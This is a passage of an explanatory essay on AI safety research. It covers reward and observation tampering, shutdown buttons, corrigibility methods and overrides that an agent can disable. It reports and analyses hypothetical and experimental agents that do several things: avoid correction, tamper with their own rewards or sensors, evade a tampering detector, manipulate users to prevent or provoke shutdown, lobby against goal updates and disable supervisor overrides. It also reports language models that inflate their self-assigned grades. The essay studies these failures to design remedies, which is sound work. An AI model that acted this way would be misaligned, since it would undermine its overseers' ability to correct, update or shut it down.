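where $m$ is the last time step. The only difference is the subscript on $\Theta^R$. The agent can't influence $\Theta^R_k$, which is already fixed when it acts, and the later functions no longer have arrows to the rewards it is maximising.

However, the later reward functions can still matter because they affect the agent's future behaviour. If the user changes the function from rewarding rocks to rewarding diamonds, the agent will later remove the rocks it has just delivered, which is bad according to its current function. In the diagram, this is the path $A_1 \to \Theta^R_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R^1_3$, where $R^1_3$ is the reward at time 3 according to the function from time 1.

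Everitt and colleagues call agents that take this into account when planning "TI-considering", where TI stands for time inconsistency. In the grid, such an agent avoids the user and the reward tiles, so it keeps its original reward function and gathers rocks. It never edits that function, but it still tampers by the paper's definition because it avoids the correction. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents would want to preserve their reward functions for the same reason.

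A "TI-ignoring" agent plans as if it will control all its later actions and keep pursuing its current objective. This removes the arrow $\Theta^R_2 \to A_2$ from its calculation, which cuts the last path from the reward function to its reward. The idea comes from work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong on agents that people can safely interrupt. In the grid, the agent neither avoids the user nor steps on the reward tiles, so the user corrects it and it gathers diamonds.

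This good result depends on the user being on the agent's path. A TI-ignoring agent has no reason to seek or avoid a correction, so if the user stood in a far corner, it would keep gathering rocks.

### Three assumptions

Cutting these arrows helps only if no other route connects the reward function to the agent's reward. Everitt and colleagues make three assumptions to rule out other routes:

- **The reward function is private.** It doesn't directly affect the state of the world, so there are no arrows $\Theta^R_t \to S_{t'}$. This fails if others can inspect the function. The agent might then rewrite it to convince them that it will cooperate.
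- **The reward function is uninformative about state transitions.** It doesn't help the agent predict how the world will respond to its actions. This fails if the user's reaction to a change in the function would reveal something useful about the environment, because the agent could then gain by changing the function to see what the user does.
- **The reward function is state-based.** The score for a future moment depends on the state at that moment, not on the reward function in force by then. Suppose the current function awards points whenever a later version of the program outputs a high number. The agent would then gain by rewriting the later version, even though it is scoring the future with its current function.

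Under all three assumptions, the only reason a TI-considering agent can have to influence its reward function is to preserve it. A TI-ignoring agent has no incentive to influence the function if the function is private and state-based. It doesn't need the assumption about information because it plans as if it will never observe the later functions. Everitt and colleagues accept that many real settings won't fully satisfy the assumptions, and recommend judging case by case how much the violations matter.

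### Learning what the user intended

A direct learning agent instead treats the user's corrections as evidence about what the user wants. It tries to maximise the intended reward, $R(S_t; \Theta^R_*)$, and uses data from the user to estimate $\Theta^R_*$. The agent cannot change $\Theta^R_*$. Under similar assumptions about the data, its only reason to influence the data is to learn more about what the user intended.

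In the grid, a direct learning agent that knows it can trust the user goes to the user as soon as possible and then gathers diamonds. But an incentive to learn more can be harmful. Everitt and colleagues point out that it might lead an agent to forcefully interrogate the user.

A counterfactual reward function agent scores what actually happens using the reward function it would have had if it had followed some fixed, safe policy. The diagram has two copies of the world, one for the agent's actual policy and one for the safe policy. No arrow leads from the agent's actual actions to the reward function in the safe-policy copy. If the safe policy is to walk to the user and stay there, an agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that the function would then have rewarded diamonds, so it gathers diamonds.

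| Agent | Reward function it uses to score future states | Effect on the tampering path | Optimal behaviour in the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Whichever one is in force at the time | Leaves it intact | Sets both values to 1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Current-reward-function, TI-considering | The one in force now | Cuts $\Theta^R_2 \to R_2$ but leaves the path through later actions | Avoids the user and the reward tiles, and gathers rocks |
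| Current-reward-function, TI-ignoring | The one in force now | Cuts $\Theta^R_2 \to R_2$ and $\Theta^R_2 \to A_2$ | Doesn't avoid the user or use the reward tiles, and gathers diamonds |
| Direct learning | The intended one, as inferred from the user's data | Replaces $\Theta^R_2$ with $\Theta^R_*$, which no action can reach | Visits the user as soon as possible and gathers diamonds |
| Counterfactual reward function | The one a safe policy would have led to | Replaces $\Theta^R_2$ with a copy that the agent's actual actions can't reach | Predicts the user's correction and gathers diamonds |

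Agents that learn what the user intended can prepare for corrections they expect, but they may ignore real ones. A direct learning agent disregards a correction it considers uninformative, and a counterfactual agent disregards one the user wouldn't have made under the safe policy. Everitt and colleagues suggest making such agents TI-ignoring about changes to the learning process. If the learning went wrong, the user could then switch off the learning process and keep the current reward function, and the agent would have no incentive to prevent this.

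### The path through the observations

An agent with a perfect reward function can still feed it false information. Everitt and colleagues model this with an environment where the agent and the reward function each receive an observation $O_t = O(S_t; \Theta^O_t)$ instead of the full state. Here $\Theta^O_t$ describes how task-relevant features relate to what the sensors show. The tampering path is now $A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$.

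Putting a photograph in front of a camera shows why $\Theta^O_t$ covers only features that matter for the task. The camera still records whatever is in front of it, so its relationship to the full state is unchanged. But the image no longer shows what the designers care about, such as whether the room is clean.

In this version of rocks and diamonds, the agent sees only four tiles, and its reward depends on how many diamonds it sees in the goal area. Visiting a certain tile adds a fake diamond to its view, like a small picture taped to the camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by filling all four tiles in its view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

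The agent in this example has some reason not to blind itself, because it uses the same observations to decide where to go. If the reward function had its own camera, the agent could tamper with that camera without losing any information, so its incentive to do so would be stronger.

One remedy is a history-based reward function, which takes every past observation and action as input. If some deterministic policy reliably does the task, such a function can give reward only as long as the agent has followed that policy. In the example, the agent would get reward only if it steps up, steps right and then stops. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that this is impractical, since a designer who knows the right policy could program it directly. It also can't solve reward function tampering in general, because a reward function no longer affects the agent's reward once the agent has replaced it.

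Bill Hibbard proposed basing the reward on what the agent believes about the world. An agent that predicts its future observations needs a summary of the past, $B_t$, such as a probability distribution over hidden states or the internal state of a neural network. An agent with fake diamonds on its lens can later clear its view, so it needs to keep track of the real diamonds to predict what it will see then. A reward function that takes $B_t$ as input could therefore count the real diamonds.

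Further training can change how the agent represents its beliefs. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. One predictive model might represent this as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function designed for one model would reward the opposite behaviour under the other, so the agent might gain by influencing the predictive model. A TI-considering agent may try to preserve the model, while a TI-ignoring agent has no incentive to influence it if the model is private and the reward function is fixed.

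Even then, the remedy works only if the reward function interprets the beliefs correctly and the beliefs contain the relevant facts. If nothing the agent could ever observe depended on whether it had done the task, a model trained to predict observations would not become more accurate by representing whether the task was done.

### What the results require of an agent

Everitt and colleagues define an RL agent as any agent that optimises a cumulative reward signal. This includes planners that search for the best sequence of actions and networks that learn by trial and error. They say the incentives will matter mainly for systems capable enough to act on them, but decline to say what type of agent those would be. Such an agent may need advanced causal reasoning, or it may not, since in their words "competence often precedes comprehension".

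The remedies apply much more narrowly. Current-reward-function optimisation requires an agent that can simulate possible futures and query its reward function about states it has never visited. In the paper's pseudocode, the TI-ignoring version predicts the states each policy would lead to, adds up their scores under the current reward function and picks the policy with the highest total. The TI-considering version also has to predict how its reward function will change, and works backwards from the last time step. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks*, an earlier paper by Everitt and colleagues, notes that the approach is easiest when the agent knows its reward function.

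A learner that only receives a number after each action has no simulated future to rescore. Some trial-and-error methods, such as Q-learning and SARSA, may still come to behave like TI-ignoring or TI-considering agents, depending on how they update their estimates.

Belief-based rewards require belief states that a reward function can read. A large neural network has internal states that summarise its past inputs, but someone would still have to work out what those states mean. Counterfactual reward functions require that the agent can predict what would have happened under a different policy, and that the causal mechanisms work the same way under both policies.

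Direct learning requires a likelihood, a formula for how probable each piece of user data is under each possible intended reward function. The agent can't learn this from experience because it never observes the intended rewards, so the designer has to supply it. Designers often assume that the user acts roughly rationally. But data that the agent has tampered with doesn't come from a rational user, so the formula is likely to be wrong in the situation it is supposed to handle.

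The five agents face the same grid but need different diagrams, so an engineer cannot tell which diagram to draw from the grid alone. The diagram for the TI-ignoring agent includes a future state that may never occur, because it is drawn on the assumption that the agent will keep its current objective. This diagram represents the agent's calculation, so an engineer can use it only after establishing that the agent calculates that way. Each remedy changes the agent's architecture, which changes the diagram.

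The paper also models only online learning, in which an agent learns while acting in the environment that produces its rewards. Everitt and colleagues expect many of the results to carry over in some form to offline training, where data collection and learning are separate, but leave the details to future work. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) argue that an agent has little or no opportunity to tamper if all its training data was collected before it acted. They expect realistic systems to alternate between collecting data, learning and acting, which would give the agent opportunities to tamper.

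### Experiments with feedback that agents can move

Kumar and colleagues built REALab to test for tampering in a simulated 3D world. Ordinary simulators deliver rewards through a channel that the agent can't touch. In REALab, the reward is the distance between two blocks on the floor, which the agent can push or carry away. The platform doesn't distinguish between changing a reward function and changing its output, since both change the number the agent receives.

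Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, used it to test a remedy that doesn't require the agent to simulate anything. At each step a supervisor gives an action a score, $\delta(s, a)$, that accounts for its long-term consequences, so the agent can choose the highest-scoring action and ignore later rewards. But if the action it takes also alters the score it receives, it will still learn to tamper. Decoupled approval avoids this by sampling two actions independently from the same policy. The agent carries out one, $a$, and asks the supervisor to score the other, $k$.

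Suppose working deserves a score of 1, tampering deserves 0, and tampering adds 10 to whatever score the agent receives at that step. An agent that tries each action half the time and asks about the action it takes receives 1 for working and 10 for tampering. With decoupling, the extra 10 is added in half of all steps, whichever action the agent asks about. The average scores are then 6 for working and 5 for tampering, so the agent learns to work.

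The proof for policy gradients, a method that adjusts a policy in proportion to the scores it receives, uses the same idea. If tampering adds an amount $c_{s'}$ that depends only on the resulting state $s'$, the expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}[(\delta(s,k) + c_{s'})\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)] = \mathbb{E}[\delta(s,k)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)].$$

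Because $a$ and $k$ are independent, the last term splits into two factors, and the second is always zero. Tampering therefore has no effect on the average update. The proof fails if an action can raise the score specifically for questions about itself. Uesato and colleagues think their assumption is too strong for many real settings.

In the main task, agents collect apples while the blocks lie nearby. An episode counts as tampering if the received feedback differs from the true feedback by more than 10 at any point.

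| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RL | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard RL with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with secure rewards had nothing to gain by tampering, so its 6% rate is a rough estimate of how often agents disturb the blocks by accident. The detector was a network that penalised suspected tampering and ended the episode. It worked well on a standard agent that had not trained against it, but an agent that trained against it learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without ending the episode.

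Ignoring later rewards produced most of the improvement, even without decoupling. The approval agents didn't seek out the blocks, but they picked them up when collecting apples brought them close. *MONA* (2025) proposes a similar training method and uses the ICI criterion to prove a result that fits this behaviour. While an ordinary RL agent can have a control incentive on every later state and reward, a MONA agent can have one only on the state and rewards that immediately follow its action. It may therefore still tamper if a single action is enough.

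The approval scores came from a network trained on the true rewards. The experiment therefore shows that decoupling can protect a good signal, but not that human supervisors could provide one. It also shows that the feedback alone doesn't determine what an agent learns to pursue. Decoupled Q-learning includes a correction for asking about some actions more often than others. Without that correction, tampering rose from 12% to 19%, and Uesato and colleagues describe a case where the uncorrected algorithm settles on tampering even though its feedback function is the same. A diagram drawn from the feedback function alone would not show this difference.

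### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested whether language models exploit a path from action to observation to reward. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to do a task and then grade their own work. In one condition the grade was the reward, while in another the models still graded themselves but the reward came from an external measure.

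The theory predicts that the models will give themselves the maximum reward. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, manipulation always earns 1, and doing the task without manipulation earns at most $r_{\text{task}} < 1$ per step. Manipulating now is then better than doing the task now by at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$, however much the agent discounts the future.

On summarisation, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with an accuracy of about 0.20 when the reward was external. Self-assigned grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they determined the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't, so much of the gap was ordinary overconfidence, and the incentive accounts for roughly 0.37 of it. The manipulation was very easy, since a model only had to write a high number. Still, the models learned it by trial and error, without planning, which supports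 Everitt and colleagues' decision not to limit the problem to agents that reason about causes.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) adapts current-reward-function optimisation to ordinary trial-and-error learners by filtering the experiences that an agent learns from. When an experience brings an unexpected reward, the method trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with that experience and one without. It then scores both copies by the agent's current estimates of reward and long-term value, and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score.

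The tests covered seven tasks, including a version of rocks and diamonds where a switch makes the agent receive +10 for rocks instead of −1. Ordinary learners exploited the flaws in the reward, while the filtered agents performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward.

The method needs components that an ordinary learner lacks: a learned reward function it can query, a way to simulate outcomes, and initial data with no tampering in it. Without that initial data, the agent did no better than an ordinary learner. The simulations used the true dynamics in all but one environment, so the results provide little evidence about agents that have to learn their own model of a complicated world. In five of the seven tasks, freezing the initial reward model worked as well as training on the true reward, which suggests that much of the benefit came from the initial data.

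In one observation-tampering task, the agent waters tomatoes, but a bucket makes every tile look like a watered tomato. The filter prevented the agent from exploiting this only when the researchers supplied a simulator that tracked the real tomatoes. Hibbard's proposal needs the agent's own beliefs to track them.

The filter would probably also make the agent resist correction. Suppose an agent has learned to value rocks and the user starts rewarding diamonds. Learning from that experience would lead the agent to gather fewer rocks. Its current estimates would score that as worse, so the filter would discard the experience. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that a poor initial estimate can entrench bad preferences. In this way their agent resembles the TI-considering one, which protects its reward function whether or not the function is right.

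## When does a diagram show an incentive to resist shutdown?

A shutdown button can create the same kind of incentive as an editable reward function. The agent can affect the button, and the button affects how much reward the agent goes on to collect. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, draw this as a diagram with two decisions:

$$D_1 \dashrightarrow H \dashrightarrow D_2 \dashrightarrow S \dashrightarrow U.$$

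The agent's early decision, $D_1$, can affect whether a human asks it to shut down. $H$ is the human's request, and $H = 0$ means "shut down". The agent then decides whether to comply, which is $D_2$. $S$ is whether the agent shuts down, with $S = 0$ if it does, and $U$ is the human's utility.

Their example is a future chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. It might steer the conversation so that the user never asks it to stop, or open a new chat window if the user does.

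Compliance and shutdown have separate nodes because an agent may comply and still not shut down, for example if it has created other agents that keep running. An arrow straight from $H$ to $S$ represents the case where a person shuts the agent down regardless of what it decides.

### Why obeying the button doesn't remove the incentive to control it

To find the agent's incentives, we replace the human's utility with the agent's reward, $R$, and apply the single-decision test to $D_1$, treating $D_2$ as an ordinary chance node. A path runs from $D_1$ through the request to the reward, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on the request. Shutdown is on the same path, and the agent may also be able to affect it more directly, such as by cutting the button's wire.

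A designer wants a response incentive at $D_2$, so that the agent changes its behaviour when someone presses the button. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt et al.) gives the shutdown button as a case where a response incentive may be desirable. But the two graphical tests together imply that a diagram that admits this response incentive also admits an ICI on the button if $D_1$ can affect the button. A diagram admits the response incentive only if the button can affect $D_2$ and $D_2$ can affect utility. With the link from $D_1$ to the button, these form a path from $D_1$ through the button to utility, which is the condition for an ICI.

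Suppose the chatbot gets a reward of 10 if it keeps running and 0 if it shuts down. It will ignore the button, so it has no reason to stop anyone from pressing it. The designers then change the reward after a press to 2 for shutting down and 0 for continuing. Now the chatbot obeys, but it would rather not receive the request. By default, the user presses the button half the time. By giving up 1 unit of reward, the chatbot can either persuade the user to press less often, which lowers the rate to 10%, or provoke the user into pressing more often, which raises it to 90%. The table shows the chatbot's expected reward for three possible shutdown rewards.

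| Reward for shutting down after a press | Leave the user alone | Persuade the user not to press | Provoke the user into pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 8.2 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 14 | 12 | 9.4 | 12.6 |

The chatbot obeys the button in every row. It manipulates the user to avoid shutdown in the top row and to cause it in the bottom row. It doesn't manipulate the user only when the shutdown reward is close to 10. At exactly 10, the model has a response incentive but no instrumental control incentive (ICI) on the button. The graph is the same for all three rewards.

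Definitions of the shutdown problem differ on whether provoking a shutdown counts as a failure. The philosopher Elliott Thornley requires an agent to shut down when someone presses the shutdown button, and not to try to prevent or cause the press. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the ban on causing shutdown requests, because encouraging shutdown may be good when the agent's actions would lead to catastrophe. An ICI covers both preventing and causing these requests, so an agent can have one and still meet this weaker requirement.

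The diagram's two decisions also matter. In their post on incentives, Everitt and colleagues note that when the whole policy is the only decision, we can no longer tell which action an incentive belongs to. If we merged $D_1$ and $D_2$, the button would be downstream of the only decision, so the diagram could no longer show the response the designer wants.

### What good shutdown behaviour requires

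Nate Soares and colleagues introduced the problem in 2015 under the name corrigibility. They wanted agents that tolerate or assist correction, don't manipulate or deceive their programmers, repair broken safety measures, and preserve people's ability to shut them down. Carey and Everitt define a version of this called shutdown instructability, which has three conditions:

- **Obedience:** $P^\pi(S = 0 \mid \mathrm{do}(H = 0)) = 1$. If someone requests shutdown, the agent shuts down.
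- **Vigilance:** The human requests shutdown whenever, given what they know, they would expect to be worse off if the agent continued. The agent has to ensure that this holds with probability 1.
- **Caution:** $\mathbb{E}^\pi[U_{S=0}] \geq 0$. Shutting the agent down would leave the human no worse off, on average, than a neutral level of 0.

Without the caution condition, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. If switching it off would cause a disaster, even a vigilant human would leave it on.

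Any shutdown instructable policy is beneficial, meaning that it gives the human an expected utility of at least 0. In any situation the human might observe where continuing would be worse than shutdown, a vigilant human requests shutdown and an obedient agent complies, so the human gets the shutdown utility. In every other situation, the outcome is at least as good as shutdown. The human's expected utility is therefore at least $\mathbb{E}^\pi[U_{S=0}]$, and caution makes that at least 0.

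This proof doesn't refer to the agent's objective or how it chooses. The conditions are about behaviour and its consequences and, as Carey and Everitt point out, don't require the agent to be a utility maximiser. A planner, a trial-and-error learner and a predictor could all satisfy them. But the conditions apply to the agent and a particular human together, so an agent could be shutdown instructable with an attentive operator but not with a careless one.

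A weaker version of obedience requires only that the agent never keeps running after a shutdown request that actually occurs. An agent that prevents all requests meets this condition trivially. The stronger version is harder to test because someone has to press the button in situations where nobody normally would.

The conditions also permit some manipulation. Carey and Everitt describe an agent that cures cancer while manipulating a human into giving it more computing power. If the overall result is good for the human, a vigilant human need not request shutdown.

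Shutdown alignment is an alternative that doesn't require constant supervision, which may be impractical. A shutdown-aligned agent shuts down in every situation where a vigilant human would request it, whether or not anyone does. Together with caution, this also guarantees a beneficial policy. Every shutdown instructable policy is shutdown aligned, but the reverse isn't true. For example, the chatbot might shut down at the right times while disobeying every instruction, by manipulating the user into requesting the opposite of what would benefit them and then doing the opposite of what they request.

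The problem appears if the user's values change so that they only want the chatbot to obey. Their expected utility is then −1, compared with 0 from shutting the chatbot down. Alexander Turner calls a policy non-obstructive if it would still do at least as well as shutdown after such changes. Carey and Everitt prove that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change that preserves vigilance. Shutdown alignment protects only the human's current interests, so a human who changes their mind may end up worse off than if they had shut the agent down.

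### Changing what the agent maximises

The most direct proposal is utility indifference, which pays the agent for what it loses by being shut down. Let $R^N$ be its normal reward and $R^S$ the reward that makes it obey a shutdown request. The agent receives an additional

$$f = \mathbb{E}[R^N \mid H = 1] - \mathbb{E}[R^S \mid H = 0]$$

when a request arrives. In the top row of the table, this is 10 − 2 = 8, which raises the shutdown reward to 10. At $D_1$, the agent then acts as if no shutdown request could ever arrive.

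An agent with utility indifference also doesn't prepare for shutdown. It may create other agents that can't be shut down, or neglect equipment that is useful only during shutdown. Carey and Everitt prove that utility indifference produces a weakly shutdown instructable policy (one with the weaker version of obedience) under four assumptions: that an indifferent agent leaves the human vigilant, that it can still obey after its action at $D_1$, that either instruction is always possible, and that shutdown is never harmful on average. The first assumption already includes much of what one would want the method to achieve.

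Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor described in 2016, removes some of these assumptions. The agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}^\pi[R^N \mid \mathrm{do}(H = 1)] + \mathbb{E}^\pi[R^S \mid \mathrm{do}(H = 0)].$$

An indifferent agent has to do well both when an intervention prevents the shutdown request and when one forces it. Its actions don't affect how much weight each case gets, so it has no incentive to influence the request, but it has a reason to remain able to obey. If some obedient policy exists, and indifference makes the agent cautious and leaves the human vigilant, then a large enough penalty for disobedience makes the agent fully shutdown instructable.

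Both methods can fail when manipulation is useful for some other reason. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, manipulating the operator increases the agent's ordinary reward and, as a side effect, sometimes stops the operator from requesting a shutdown they want. Neither kind of indifferent agent has an ICI on the request, but both manipulate the operator and then obey whatever request they receive. The operator's expected utility is −1/4, while shutdown would give 0.

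An agent needs particular abilities to pursue the objectives that utility indifference and causal indifference specify. Utility indifference requires estimates of the reward with and without the button being pressed, and causal indifference requires predictions about the effects of interventions. A planner could simulate these interventions in a causal model. A trial-and-error learner could get suitable data if its designers pressed the button at random during training, but not if people pressed it in response to the agent's behaviour.

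*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a method in which an agent predicts the total reward it would get by rejecting a shutdown signal. The agent receives that predicted amount as its reward whether it accepts or rejects, plus a bonus if it accepts. It gives no weight to later rewards, so it has no reason to seek the bonus in advance. In a small gridworld, the agent accepted shutdown 89% of the time, compared with 9% for an agent that simply received a large reward for shutting down. The method depends on an accurate prediction of what would happen after a rejection.

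In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the agent maximises the human's utility without knowing exactly what the human values, so a shutdown request is evidence that continuing would be bad. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved, in a simple model of this situation called the off-switch game, that the agent has an incentive to obey a human who gives optimal instructions.

The result depends on the agent's beliefs as well as its objective. In another of Carey and Everitt's examples, an operator wants one of three actions, and manipulation may or may not distort the operator's report in a predictable way. A CIRL agent manipulates the operator and corrects for the distortion it expects. If it is wrong about how the operator reacts, its expected utility is −2/3, whereas an agent that left the operator alone and followed the report would achieve 2/3. In a generalisation of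 the off-switch game by Garber and colleagues, cited in *The Oversight Game* (2025), even aligned agents may resist shutdown because they know something the human doesn't.

Carey and Everitt's own algorithm maximises any chosen reward subject to obedience, vigilance and caution. If some policy meets all three constraints, the algorithm always returns one that is shutdown instructable. But the definitions of vigilance and caution use the human's true utility function. Designers who could write that function down could have the agent maximise it directly, and would need a shutdown button much less. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this and suggest approximations, such as training agents to explain their plans and penalising large or irreversible effects.

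*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that adjusting a single reward can make an agent corrigible. It considers environments where the agent can shut down and get 0 forever, or rewire its reward to a constant more than twice the highest normal reward. If the agent maximises the discounted sum of a single reward function, no choice of that function satisfies all five of the paper's corrigibility criteria across this class of environments. The result doesn't depend on how the agent finds its policy, but it assumes that the agent values the rewired reward. The current-reward-function agents in the previous section would score the future after rewiring differently.

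### Holtman's safety layer

Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, extends indifference from a stop button to any change of goal. People upload a "payload" reward function through an input terminal, and can replace it later or use the terminal to make the agent switch itself off. A fixed "container" reward function refers to whichever payload is in force. Let $i$ be the current payload, $p$ the payload one step earlier, and $x$ the rest of the world. The container reward is

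$$R_{\text{sl}} = \begin{cases} i(x, x') & \text{if } i = p \\ i(x, x') + V^*_p - V^*_i & \text{if } i \neq p, \end{cases}$$

where $V^*_p$ and $V^*_i$ are the most that an agent could expect to earn from now on if it kept the old or the new payload forever. When the payload changes, the balancing term $V^*_p - V^*_i$ compensates the agent for exactly what it loses, or takes away what it gains.

Holtman tested this in a simulated car factory. The agent initially earns 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After its sixth action, people upload a new payload that gives −2 for each petrol car. At each step, the agent can build ten cars of either type, or build nine petrol cars and use the remaining resources to lobby for a delay. Without the balancing term, the agent lobbies, and if its lobbying is effective enough, the update never happens. With the term, it doesn't lobby at any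 level of lobbying power Holtman tried.

Holtman proves that the agent always acts as if its current payload will never change. This removes the incentive to control the update but also makes the agent plan badly. In another simulation, the agent stops production just before the update so that it can build extra equipment for petrol cars, then never uses that equipment. Holtman compares this to a government agency that follows its current policy until the day the policy changes.

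He also proves that the agent is indifferent to who or what controls the future signals from the terminal. The proof assumes that the signals inside the agent's computer affect the rest of the world only through the agent's actions, which is similar to the previous section's assumption that the reward function is private. But the agent may still care about the physical terminal, which it might take apart for spare parts, and about the people who use it.

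A variation on the factory example shows why that matters. If the agent keeps building petrol cars after the update, people conclude that it is faulty and disable its petrol equipment. The agent plans as if it will always build petrol cars, so it expects this to happen and lobbies to delay these events. It lobbies only when it has an intermediate level of lobbying power, and it remains indifferent to the signal throughout. Carey and colleagues had warned about a similar proxy problem with the recommender.

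### Two agents with the same diagram

Holtman also drew a causal influence diagram of his agent, with separate nodes at each time step for the input terminal, the rest of the world, the action and the reward. He found that the same diagram "also perfectly models" the baseline agent, which lobbies. The balancing term depends on the terminal and the state of the world, which already have arrows to the reward, so adding the term changes the function at the reward node without adding or removing an arrow.

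The agent's actions can affect the terminal through the people who use it, so the diagram has a path from action to terminal to reward and admits an instrumental control incentive on the terminal for both agents. The baseline agent has this incentive, but the agent with the safety layer does not, because the balancing term cancels the effect. The theorem allows such false positives. A structural causal influence model would distinguish the two agents because their reward functions differ.

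Carey and Everitt draw indifferent agents differently from Holtman. Their diagram has no path from $D_1$ to the request that the agent uses to evaluate its plans, so it rules out the ICI. It represents a simplified version of the agent's objective, in which the compensation has cancelled out the effect of the request. Holtman's diagram shows the reward as programmed. In later work on counterfactual planners, Holtman likewise drew a separate diagram of the world in which an agent plans.

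Both diagrams can be correct for the same agent, but only Carey and Everitt's shows that the agent lacks this incentive. An engineer can justify drawing that diagram only by knowing that the compensation is exact. Holtman's balancing term is exact only if $V^*_p$ and $V^*_i$ are, and calculating those requires solving two planning problems at the moment of the update. If a learned system estimates them and sets the compensation too low, the agent again gains by delaying the update, as the chatbot does in the top row of the table. The reward node in Holtman's diagram has the same arrows whether or not the compensation is exact.

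## Do different learning algorithms have the same incentives in the same environment?

Holtman's two agents had different incentives because they had different reward functions. Langlois and Everitt (2021) kept the environment and the reward function fixed and changed only the learning algorithm, so their paper is the most direct test, within reinforcement learning, of whether incentives depend on how an agent learns. In their setting, a supervisor or a fault can replace the action the agent chose. Some algorithms learn to avoid these overrides, and others learn to act as if the overrides didn't exist.

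### Actions that something else can change

In an ordinary MDP, the environment always executes the action that the policy selects. A modified-action Markov decision process (MAMDP) adds an action selection function,

$$\mathcal{P}_A(a \mid \pi, s),$$

which gives the probability that the environment executes action $a$ in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. An MDP is the special case where $\mathcal{P}_A(a \mid \pi, s) = \pi(a \mid s)$. An optimal policy for a MAMDP maximises the expected return from the actions that the environment actually executes.

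The function takes the whole policy as input, not just the action chosen in the current state, so an override can depend on what the agent would do in other states. For example, a supervisor might run the policy in a simulator or examine a neural network's activations before letting the agent proceed. MAMDPs can also represent exploration noise, a robot with a damaged motor, or a policy that loses accuracy when engineers compress it for cheaper hardware.

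### Four objectives

Reinforcement learning has several standard definitions of a good policy. They agree in an MDP but not in a MAMDP.

Black-box search methods, such as evolution strategies, try out many policies and favour those that earn the most. Their objective is reward maximisation:

$$\pi^{\text{RM}} \in \arg\max_\pi \tilde{J}(\pi),$$

where $\tilde{J}(\pi)$ is the expected return of $\pi$ with overrides included.

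These methods use only the total reward, which already reflects any overrides. A policy meets this objective if and only if it is optimal for the MAMDP.

Q-learning estimates $Q(s,a)$, the value of executing action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. Its objective is Bellman optimality:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathcal{R}(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \mathcal{P}_S(s,a)} \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

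The policy picks the action with the highest $Q$. The function $\mathcal{P}_A$ doesn't appear in this equation, because the maximum uses the best next action whether or not the environment would execute it. The resulting policy is optimal for the underlying MDP without overrides.

SARSA replaces the maximum with an average over the next action, so that $Q$ measures the value of the current policy. In a MAMDP, the designer has to decide which next action to use. Virtual SARSA samples it from the agent's own policy, and empirical SARSA uses the action that the environment executed:

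$$Q^{\text{virtual}}(s,a) = \mathcal{R}(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \mathcal{P}_S(s,a)}\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi(s')}\, Q^{\text{virtual}}(s',a')$$

$$Q^{\text{empirical}}(s,a) = \mathcal{R}(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \mathcal{P}_S(s,a)}\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \mathcal{P}_A(\cdot \mid \pi, s')}\, Q^{\text{empirical}}(s',a')$$

In both versions, the policy again picks the action with the highest $Q$. The virtual equation is the ordinary MDP equation, so virtual SARSA has the same solution as Q-learning. The empirical equation correctly accounts for later overrides. But when the agent picks its current action, it compares the values of executing each action and ignores the chance that the environment will execute a different one.

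### An example with a corridor

Suppose an agent has to walk through a corridor to reach a goal that gives a reward of 1. A coin flip at the start determines whether a flag is up, but the agent can't see the flag until it reaches the corridor. If the flag is up, a supervisor overrides every attempt to move through the corridor, so the agent stays there and gets a reward of 0. Before it enters, the agent can disable the override, which reduces its reward by 0.2. The table shows the ideal values under each objective, ignoring discounting.

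| Objective | Walk in | Disable the override first | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | 0.5 | 0.8 | Disable |
| Bellman optimality (Q-learning) | 1 | 0.8 | Walk in |
| Virtual SARSA | 1 | 0.8 | Walk in |
| Empirical SARSA | 0.5 | 0.8 | Disable |

The expected return used in reward maximisation includes the half of all episodes in which the supervisor halts the agent. Q-learning, however, values the corridor at 1 even when the flag is up, because moving forward would give a reward of 1 if the environment executed the move. The Q-learner therefore does not disable the override and receives an average reward of 0.5, although disabling it would give 0.8.

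### Two ways to avoid an override

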